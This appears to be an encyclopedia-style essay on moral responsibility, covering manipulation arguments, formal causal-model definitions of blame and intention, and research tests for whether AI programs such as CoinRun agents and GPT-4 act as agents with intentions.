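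Those who reject historical conditions think that only Beth's present state matters. They grant that the neuroscientists wronged her, but reply that nobody else has full control over how they got their values either (and an AI system gets its values from training). McKenna has defended this reply. Galen Strawson uses similar reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, that nobody is ultimately responsible for their choices. To be ultimately responsible for a choice, he argues, someone would have to be responsible for the values behind it. She would have to have chosen those values on the basis of earlier values that she had also chosen, and so on without end. Robert Kane answers that a person can shape her own character when she is torn between two options and nothing determines which she will choose. Many critics doubt that this gives her any more control.

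Derk Pereboom first turned the comparison between manipulated and ordinary people into an argument in 1995. In his 2001 version, he describes four variants of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum endorses his desire to kill her, could have resisted it, and responds to reasons in the way that Fischer and Ravizza require.

| Case | What determines Plum's reasoning |
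|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists control it directly with a device like a radio |
| 2 | Neuroscientists have programmed him to reason in this way |
| 3 | His society and culture have formed his character |
| 4 | The past and the laws of nature, as for everyone in a deterministic universe |

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between successive cases is enough to make him responsible. If so, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe.

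Some critics reply that direct control removes Plum's responsibility for a reason that does not apply to ordinary people. This may be true of the first case, but the reason is harder to identify in the second, where he reasons without interference. McKenna argues in the opposite direction, from the judgement that Plum is responsible in the fourth case to the conclusion that, if the cases are alike, he is also responsible in the first. The dispute then depends on whether we are less willing to give up the judgement that Plum is not responsible in the first case or the judgement that he is responsible in the fourth.

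Pereboom argues that people would also lack the required freedom if determinism were false. He would still keep some practices of blame to protect victims, repair relationships and help wrongdoers improve. Smart would have recognised these aims, though Pereboom would direct such blame only at people who have acted wrongly.

### Consistency as a condition of responsibility

Suppose a hypnotist gives a bank clerk a desire to hand money to any man in a red tie. Doing so has a utility of 1,000 for her, and nothing else has a utility above 100. Her preferences can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. She compares the chances of success sensibly and chooses the best way to get the money past her manager. A decision theorist could say she has an unusually strong taste, but few people would blame her for the theft.

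Psychopaths, as philosophers usually describe them, are a harder case, because nobody has tampered with their minds. They can pursue their aims competently but cannot respond properly to moral reasons. Watson and Wallace think their grasp of morality is too shallow for full responsibility, while Scanlon thinks their general ability to reason leaves them open to blame. The two sides could agree on all of a psychopath's credences and utilities and still disagree about this.

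Ordinary people, by contrast, break the axioms and remain responsible. Many make the choices that Allais and Ellsberg described. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* discusses an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and asked whether they would sell it for those sums. Those given the mug tended to want more money for it, although both groups were deciding whether to end up with a mug or with cash. It is not obvious which answers were correct, but no one would accept the inconsistency as an excuse for a student who stole a mug.

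Breaking the axioms may not be irrational. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses Chrisoula Andreou's view that rationality permits disorderly preferences and may require people to choose against their preferences to avoid defeating their own aims.

Still, responsibility seems to require some consistency. If the woman with the basketball ticket treated every reason as she treats its price, we could not tell what she was trying to do, and it would be hard to find an attitude in her conduct that we could resent. People with the Allais preferences break an axiom too, but we can see that they want to be certain of getting the $2400, and we could blame them if they cheated to get it.

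## From 2003: defining intention and blame with probabilities and utilities

Frankfurt, Watson, and Fischer and Ravizza all thought that responsibility depends on something that a person's credences and utilities leave out. Since the early 2000s, a few computer scientists have tried to see how far they can define intention and blame without it. Their formulas start from what the agent believed, what she wanted and what causes what. One aim is to let machines work out who is responsible for a harm.

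### The trolley as a pair of equations

These definitions rest on causal models, which are sets of equations stating how each feature of a situation depends on others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, introduce them with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A man can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Let $A$ be 1 if he pulls the lever and 0 if he doesn't, $O_1$ be 1 if the five die, and $O_2$ be 1 if the one person dies. Then

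$$O_1=1-A,\qquad O_2=A$$

The right-hand side of each equation determines the left. To find what would have happened if the man had acted differently, we set $A$ to a different value, leave the other equations unchanged and solve them again. Events before his choice stay the same, as in causal decision theory.

One event can cause another even if the second would have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, yet she broke it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl account for this by letting us hold other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause.

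### Votes and bullets

Causation defined in this way is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a measure that comes in degrees. If eleven people vote and Mr B beats Mr G by 11–0, each voter is a cause of his victory, but each seems less responsible for it than if he had won 6–5. Their measure is

$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this one act. In the 11–0 vote, five other people must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 vote no other change is needed, and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. If the vote had been 1,001–0, each voter's degree would have been 1/501. Anyone whose act was not a cause gets 0.

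Each of the six voters on the winning side of the close vote has a degree of 1, so the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They also depend on what counts as one change. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers an election in which one person controls eight votes and another controls three, and both back the winner. The first voter is decisive, so his degree is 1. The second would become decisive if the first split his votes 4–4, which counts as one change, so the second voter's degree is 1/2. If the rules forbade splitting, no change by the first voter would make the second decisive, and the second voter's degree would be 0.

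Degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the agent's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by her credence in each. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

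Neither measure accounts for what else the agent could have done or what she intended. Chockler and Halpern give the example of President Truman, who by their definition was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They add that to judge his decision morally, we would also have to know his alternatives and what their consequences would have been.

### The degree of blameworthiness

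Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in the alternatives. Suppose an agent does $a$ when she could have done $a'$, and a bad outcome $\varphi$ follows. They begin with how much more likely she thought $a$ made it:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\big(0,\;P(\varphi\text{ if }a)-P(\varphi\text{ if }a')\big)$$

This cannot be the whole of blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame Bob. So they reduce the figure according to how much more the alternative would have cost the agent in effort, time, danger or distress. If $c(a)$ is the expected cost of an act, the degree of blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

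$$db_N(a,a',\varphi)=\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}$$

The number $N$ must be greater than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest figure we get from comparing her act with each alternative.

In one example, six people will die if a man does not pull a lever. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability only 0.2. He does nothing. For the sixth death, $\delta$ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and if pulling the lever costs nothing, his degree of blameworthiness for that death is also 0.8. For the other five deaths it is 0, because he could not have affected them. If pulling the lever costs him 2 and $N$ is 10, his blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × 8/10 = 0.64.

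But the example doesn't require $N$ to be 10. With $N$ at 100 the man's blameworthiness is 0.784, and with $N$ at 2.5 it is 0.16. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that $N$ will vary with the situation and that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective. Two judges who agree about everything the man believed and wanted can therefore reach very different figures if they disagree about how much anyone should have to give up for a stranger.

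The formula gives an odd result for the bakery's mechanic. He thought that passing the van raised the probability of an accident from 0 to 0.05, and staying to replace the brake line would have lowered his utility by 1. With $N$ at 10, he is blameworthy for the stallholder's injury to degree 0.05 × 9/10 = 0.045. A saboteur who cut the line and was certain of a crash would score 1. The saboteur should score higher, but 0.045 seems very low for the mechanic. Anyone who takes a small risk with another person's life gets a low score, even if the reason is trivial.

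Selfishness also reduces blameworthiness under this formula, because the agent's own utilities determine how much he would lose by staying. If the mechanic valued his free hour at 8, his blameworthiness would fall to 0.05 × 2/10 = 0.01. We could replace his utilities with those of a reasonable person, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree about what those are.

They openly recommend replacing an agent's beliefs in this way. Suppose a man drinks several bottles of beer, thinks he is safe to drive and runs over a pedestrian. He is hardly blameworthy by his own credences, so they say we should use the credences he ought to have had. Lawyers do the same. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given his own beliefs, but high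 given the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The prosecuting lawyer has to persuade the court to use the beliefs he would have had.

If the mechanic's evidence was consistent with any probability from 0.02 to 0.2 that the brake line would fail, his blameworthiness is between 0.018 and 0.18. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest sets of probabilities as a topic for further research. The formula doesn't determine which beliefs the mechanic should have had, which is much of what people would argue about in his case.

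### A test for intention

The man who diverts the trolley is fully blameworthy, in this technical sense, for the death on the side track, because he raised its probability from 0 to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that other people might call him "responsible" instead. He did not intend the death, though, and they define intention separately to explain why.

The basic idea is that someone intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his act made no difference to it. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

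This simple version fails if Louis wants both of them dead. Suppose each death is worth 50 to him, and the risk of prison lowers his expected utility by 20. Planting the bomb is then worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would get only 50 by doing nothing, so he would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. Likewise, if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple version therefore implies that he intends neither death, which is absurd. He would stay at home only if both were going to die anyway, since he would then get 100 by doing nothing.

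The full definition therefore looks for a group of outcomes. An agent who does $a$ intends to affect the outcomes in $O$ if some group $O'$ that includes them meets two conditions:

1. If the outcomes in $O'$ were fixed as $a$ would have left them, some alternative would be at least as good as $a$:

$$EU(a)\;\le\;\max_{a'\in REF(a)}EU\big(a'\text{ with }O'\text{ fixed as under }a\big)$$

2. No smaller part of $O'$ meets the first condition.

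The reference set $REF(a)$ contains the alternatives with which we compare the act. If Louis only wants Rufus dead, fixing Rufus's death is enough to keep Louis at home, so the second condition excludes Sibella's death from $O'$.

We also need to know which result the agent was hoping for. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether her patient lives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends a particular result if she thinks her act might produce it and no other result she thinks possible has a higher expected utility. So the surgeon intends the patient to live, even if he dies from the operation.

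In the trolley case, let each death count as −1 for the man at the lever.

| What is fixed in advance | Pull | Don't pull |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −5 |
| The five survive | −1 | 0 |
| The one person dies | −1 | −6 |

Leaving the lever alone is at least as good as pulling it only if the five are safe anyway. So he intends to save them, and the death on the side track is a side effect. The same test distinguishes the two bomber pilots, since only the terror bomber would have no reason to fly if the children were going to die anyway.

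It also gives a more precise answer about the man who drills to put up a shelf and is rather pleased that he will wake his neighbour. Suppose the shelf has a utility of 10 for him, waking the neighbour has a utility of 1, and the effort of drilling has a utility of −2. Drilling then has a total utility of 9, but he would not drill if the shelf were already up, so waking the neighbour is a side effect. If the effort has a utility of only −0.5, he would drill just to wake his neighbour even with the shelf up, so by this definition he intends both. That is plausible in his case, but the definition also implies that when an act has no downside, every welcome effect counts as intended.

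### Who draws the model

In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people. If the man pulls the lever, the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by John Mikhail showing that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible here than in the ordinary case.

Whether the man intends to kill in this version depends on how we write the equations. Suppose we use separate variables for the trolley hitting the person, the person dying and the trolley stopping, and the hit causes the other two. If the hit were going to happen anyway, the man could leave the lever alone and get the same result, so he intends the hit. If only the death were going to happen anyway, he would still need to pull the lever to save the five, so he does not intend the death. But if we leave out the hit and say that the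 death stops the trolley, he intends the death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this. They think the simpler model is appropriate if the man cannot even imagine hitting the person without killing him. The choice of variables then depends on how the man thinks, which seems right for a definition of intention but would be hard for a court to check. A defendant could also describe almost any killing in enough detail to make the death a side effect of something else. The reply would have to be that intending to run someone over with a trolley is bad enough, even without intending to kill them.

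The modeller also has to choose the reference set. Suppose a man can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He assigns a utility of 10 to each life saved, −10.5 to ruining his new shoes, which would happen if he saved Tom and Jim, and −1 to the trouble of any rescue. Saving Tom and Jim therefore has a utility of 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5, and saving George has a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, so he saves George.

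If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to keep his shoes clean. If we also compare it with saving the other two, he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer, and suggest that the reference set should include whatever society regards as the moral choice. That answer seems more accurate, but it makes his intention depend partly on other people's standards, even though his state of mind is the same in both comparisons. Perhaps they could say instead that he considered the other rescue himself and rejected it because of the shoes.

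Another difficulty is that the definition uses expected utility to work out what someone would have done if an outcome had been fixed, which is a poor guide to people who choose badly or by another rule. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending an act, as opposed to an outcome. The agent must have had an alternative, and no alternative may have had a higher expected utility. By this definition, a woman who is almost certain of rain and hates getting wet does not intend to leave her umbrella at home, even if she pauses at the door, looks at it and walks out without it.

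Davidson's terrified climber raises the opposite problem. If letting go of the rope had the highest expected utility, the definition seems to count it as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that the climber had no alternatives at the moment he let go. This gives the right result, but whoever applies the definition must already know that he had lost control of his hands in order to leave "hold on" out of his options, and the definition doesn't help them judge that.

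### How people judge

Ordinary people do not seem to use the word "intentionally" as this definition suggests. In a well-known experiment from *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003), some people read about a company chairman whose vice-president proposes a new programme that will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Other people read the same story, except that the programme helped the environment.

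Knobe reports that 82 per cent of those who read the first version said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. He got similar results with another pair of stories. According to *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, later experiments have found the same pattern with other cases, in other cultures and at different ages.

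The chairman's credences are the same in both versions, and he gives the environment a utility of 0 in both. He would still start the programme if the effect on the environment were going to happen anyway, so by the counterfactual test he intended neither the harm nor the help. Knobe asked about acting intentionally, which in ordinary speech may cover side effects that someone knowingly accepts. That wouldn't explain why people judge the two versions differently, because the chairman knowingly accepted both the harm and the help. The badness of the harm must somehow affect what people say.

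*The Knobe Effect* divides the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not. If the explanation lies in the concept, no definition built only from the agent's credences and utilities can capture that concept, because they don't include the badness of the harm. If people are instead expressing blame when they say "intentionally", the definition of intention could still be correct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of blame and praise has the asymmetry that Knobe found. In their system a person can be blameworthy for an outcome he did not intend, but praiseworthy only for one he did intend. The chairman is therefore blameworthy for the harm but not praiseworthy for the help. They did not design the rule to explain Knobe's results, and it would do so only if blame influences people's answers.

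The counterfactual test does better with judgements about what is permissible. *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) used a closely related definition to model how people judge familiar and new trolley problems. Earlier programs could infer a person's beliefs and desires from her actions by assuming that she was rational, and this one also infers her intentions. It represents her decision as an influence diagram, a chart that links her options to their effects and her utilities, and looks for the smallest set of effects that would remove her reason to act if they were already settled.

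Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report results from these experiments that fit the idea that people consider utilities. The more people on the main track, the more participants think it permissible to pull the lever. When only one person is on the main track, participants are more willing to permit it if that person is the agent's brother than if he is a stranger. The agent presumably gains more utility from saving his brother. But the agent's utility cannot be all that matters to participants. An agent who hated the person on the side track would gain utility from killing him, and it is hard to believe that this would make pulling the lever more acceptable. A later version of the model combines utility with a form of the doctrine of double effect, which could count against such an agent because he would intend the death.

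Fiery Cushman showed in 2008 that people judge how wrong an act was largely by what the agent believed and intended, but judge how much to punish her by what she caused as well. The mechanic's degree of blameworthiness is the same whether the brakes fail on the hill or hold all day, so it can correspond at most to the judgement of wrongness.

The psychologists Bernard Weiner and Kelly Shaver likewise distinguished between causing something, being responsible for it and being to blame for it, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) still relies on their models. Weiner held that responsibility depends especially on whether the agent could have acted otherwise, and that mitigating circumstances can then reduce blame. In *Mental states* (2026), Kupfer and colleagues point out that moral judgements also depend on the person affected, including how much she can suffer and whether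 she consented. The trolley equations have no variable for whether the person on the side track consented to being there.

### When the harm would have happened anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner retell Frankfurt's story about Jones and Black. In their version, Jones poisons a man named Smith of his own accord, while Black stands by, ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith instead. The poisoning causes the death for the same reason that Suzy's throw breaks the bottle. Jones also intends the death. His blameworthiness depends on what he believes about Black. It is close to 1 if he has never heard of Black and 0 if he is certain that Black would have got Smith killed anyway.

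They find this reasonable, and compare Jones to a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. They add that nobody could be certain that the army would succeed, so the voter's blameworthiness would be low but not 0. This would probably not satisfy Frankfurt, and a murderer does not seem to become less guilty by learning that his victim would die anyway.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had proposed a different test in "An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility" (2012). They require that the person acted as an agent, that her act was causally relevant to the outcome and that she had an opportunity to avoid it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) illustrates this with two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death. Braham and van Hees count an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some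 set of conditions that was enough for the outcome. Each shot was enough by itself, so each assassin caused the death.

Braham and van Hees also interpret avoidance differently. They ask whether the agent could have made it less likely that *her own act* would cause the outcome, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether she could have made the outcome itself less likely. If two assassins are each certain that the other will shoot, neither can make the victim any safer, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives both a blameworthiness of 0. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, both are responsible, because each could have refused to be a cause.

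Beckers agrees with them about the assassins but gives a case in which their condition fails. A bomb will explode if either of two switches is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on his switch. The second assassin turns on his own switch, which makes the explosion certain. The first leaves his switch off, and the bomb explodes.

The second assassin is plainly responsible. The bomb has several detonators, one of which works only if the first switch is on and the second is off. If he had left his switch off, that detonator would have fired whenever the first assassin turned his on, and leaving it off would have counted as a cause. He therefore had a 0.6 chance of causing the explosion if he left his switch off, but only a 0.4 chance if he turned it on. Turning it on guaranteed the explosion but minimised the probability that he would be a cause of it,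 so Braham and van Hees's condition excuses him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula instead gives him a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

Beckers combines the two conditions. A person whose act caused an outcome is responsible for it if she believed that another act would have made the outcome less likely. She is also responsible if another act would have left it equally likely but made her less likely to be its cause. This definition gives the right answer for both the assassins and the bomb. He also defines a degree of responsibility as the sum of the two differences in probability, with the second multiplied by a weight, α, which somebody has to choose, as with $N$.

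Suppose one assassin reliably shoots and the other almost never does, but today both shoot. If each knows the other's habits, the reliable one believes that the victim would probably survive without him, while the other believes that his own shot will make little difference. By Beckers's measure, the reliable assassin is more responsible. In experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado, people likewise held the person who acted as usual more responsible when either of two acts was enough to produce the outcome. When both acts were needed, they held the person who acted out of character more responsible, which also agrees with Beckers's measure.

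Larger groups make the problem worse. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die. Each correctly believed that his own catch would make almost no difference, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0, yet the group is clearly to blame.

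Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blameworthiness first. They compare what happened with what the fishermen could have brought about by coordinating, for instance by installing sensors to monitor the catch, and reduce the figure according to how difficult or expensive coordination would have been. If no two fishermen speak the same language, even the group has little blame. They then divide the total using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They suppose that the members join the group one at a time, and give each person the average amount, over every possible order, by which his arrival increases the group's blameworthiness. If the group's figure is 0.9 and the fishermen are interchangeable, each gets 0.009. Each share is still tiny, but the shares now add up to the group's blameworthiness.

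All of these definitions allow an agent to be blamed for failing to reduce a probability. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, uses a stricter definition, under which someone is to blame only if she knew how to prevent the outcome. Suppose a guard knows that cutting one of two wires will defuse a bomb, but not which one, and she does nothing. By Naumov's definition she is not to blame, because she did not know how to prevent the explosion. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, her blameworthiness is 0.5 if cutting a wire would have been no burden to her, since a guess would have halved the probability of an explosion. Their answer seems better here, because most people would expect her at least to try.

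### Repairs to the definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of which result an agent intends. Their example is a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. It can show a user something that suits his taste or something addictive, and he will watch either. Occasionally he falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest score, but the program cannot make this happen.

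Under the 2018 definition, an agent intends the best result it thinks possible. This implies that the program intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, which the program cannot influence, and does not intend him to watch while awake, even though that is why it chose the video. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a milder form of the problem. They thought it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5 million, and suggested "hopes" as a better word.

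Ward and colleagues let us fix an outcome in some circumstances and leave it open in others. They look for the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances for which fixing the outcomes would remove the agent's reason for acting as it did. Circumstances in which the user falls asleep never belong to that set, because the program's choice makes no difference there. They prove that under their definition an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, according to its own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. The definition still needs a reference set, and its results still depend on the choice of variables.

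They also offer a version that doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. An observer fixes an outcome in advance, and if the agent then changes what it does, it intended that outcome. The two versions agree when the agent would maximise expected utility whichever outcome was fixed, and would change course only for a strict gain. Ward and colleagues have applied this behavioural test to game-playing programs and language models.

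The test is easy to pass, however. A thermostat stops turning the heating on if we guarantee that the room will stay warm, so by this test it intended to warm the room. Dennett might accept that. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test attributes intentions to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. The test also seems to imply that a person who keeps drilling out of habit after the shelf is up never intended to put it up.

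Some programs learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards in which situations, without building a model of the world. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) asks whether such a program can have intentions in the legal sense. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. If training rewards a program for a result and makes it more likely to choose the acts that produce it, one could say that it wants the result and acts accordingly. The paper admits that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since a program without a model has no information about what its acts lead to.

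Agreement on a definition does not seem close. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which has its own quantitative measure of intention, calls a formal definition an open problem. It notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems described the attempt to find one as "the road to hell".

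## 2018 to 2026: testing AI systems for preferences and intentions

The formulas for intention and blame assume an agent with beliefs and utilities. To apply them to a computer program, we first have to decide whether the program is an agent and, if so, what it prefers. Daniel Dennett's test was whether attributing beliefs and desires to a thing helps us predict it. Since 2018, AI researchers have turned this test and some rivals into calculations. More recently, they have asked language models, which are programs trained to continue text, thousands of questions about preferences.

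### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, contrast two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. We can describe it as a device, by giving a rule that links inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by giving a goal and assuming that it mostly does what serves the goal. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be on each description. If she starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

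$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

Suppose a cleaning robot crosses a room by a certain route. An agent heading for its charger would take that route with probability 0.6, and a robot that only reacts to walls would take it with probability 0.02. If the two kinds of robot were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this one is an agent is 0.6/0.62, or about 0.97.

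In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. A device's moves depend on the square in front of it and the direction of its last move, also with occasional errors. We can convert the published figures into odds.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
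| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | about 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | about 100,000 to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy triangle gets higher odds of being an agent than the efficient one because it made more moves, which gave more evidence that it was heading for a destination. Random movement is attributed to a device only because the observer has to choose between "agent" and "device", and both descriptions fit badly.

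The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. Another triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. It is clearly an agent if the observer allows for agents that change their goals, but the device description fits better if every agent must keep a single goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective in this way. They also discuss a part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead. Described as a device, this part is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. It is much easier to describe it as wanting to win, so on this approach a program can be an agent without planning.

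### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not trying to stop the water, and it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues warn that if we look only at what a system actually does, we may mistake such a rock for an agent because it is perfectly suited to stopping the water.

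Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If we usually put the cheese on the left, or made the ice so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way, going left would be better. The mouse is an agent if it would go left in such cases, but not if it would always go right, even though it would get just as much cheese in the original arrangement.

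The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for instance over many trials. If we move the cheese once without the mouse knowing and the mouse goes the wrong way, it may still have been after the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because it responds to the temperature but not to changes in what its switch does. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler that works from the same switch, the thermostat would keep turning it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Yet an ordinary thermostat passes the behavioural test for intention that Ward and colleagues later proposed.

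Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The researchers make the same point about most programs that learn by trial and error. The program's policy is fixed once training ends, so the agent is usually the whole training process rather than the finished program. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

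Language models fit this scheme less well. Training fixes their parameters too, but a user can describe a change in the world to a trained model, and its answers may change accordingly. Ward and colleagues rely on this when they argue that language models can have intentions.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Being goal-directed might be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better we can predict its choices if we assume that it has a certain goal than if we guess at random. They use the idea of noisy rationality, on which better options are more likely but not certain. For a single choice among $n$ options, the score is

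$$\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log P_\beta(\text{choice})-\log\tfrac1n\Big],\qquad P_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta\,EU(a)}$$

The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal, and we choose whichever β predicts its behaviour best.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is log 2, which gives a predicted probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 for going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability of the mouse's actual choice is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for predicting each side with probability 0.5. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

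A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, though they suggest the score could be given a minus sign if we prefer. The score falls when a goal becomes easier to achieve. In a small simulated world, enlarging the area that counted as the goal lowered the score of a program that always did the best thing, because more of the possible behaviors would then have succeeded.

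If we don't know a system's goal, we can search for the one that gives the highest score. The search is informative only if we limit it to goals about something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. Otherwise, any program that always does the same thing in the same situation perfectly achieves the goal of doing just that. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the walker who wants whatever she in fact does has the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. We would first have to say what it might be trying to change outside the text.

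The measure cannot always distinguish ends from means. If a mouse's choices affect whether it gets the cheese only by changing its position, the mouse will seem at least as goal-directed towards the position as towards the cheese. A low score may also mean only that we looked at the wrong variables.

### Coins, bananas and an ambulance

Ward and colleagues test what a system intends by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the system's behaviour changes. They apply this to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One program, trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, kept running to the end of the level when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. By this test, it had never intended to get the coin, although it had collected coins in training. Another program, trained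 with coins in many places, changed course for the coin, so by the same test it did intend to get it. An observer who had seen only the original levels could not have told the two programs apart.

Ward and colleagues also give a few demonstrations with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for medical help and not to treat himself. When the researchers add that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 advises him to chew an aspirin if he is not allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get help.

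In another case, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when he mentioned an apple. The apple is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 was not just reacting to the name of a fruit. The ambulance case has no such control, so some other reassuring sentence, such as that a neighbour had come round, might have changed the advice too.

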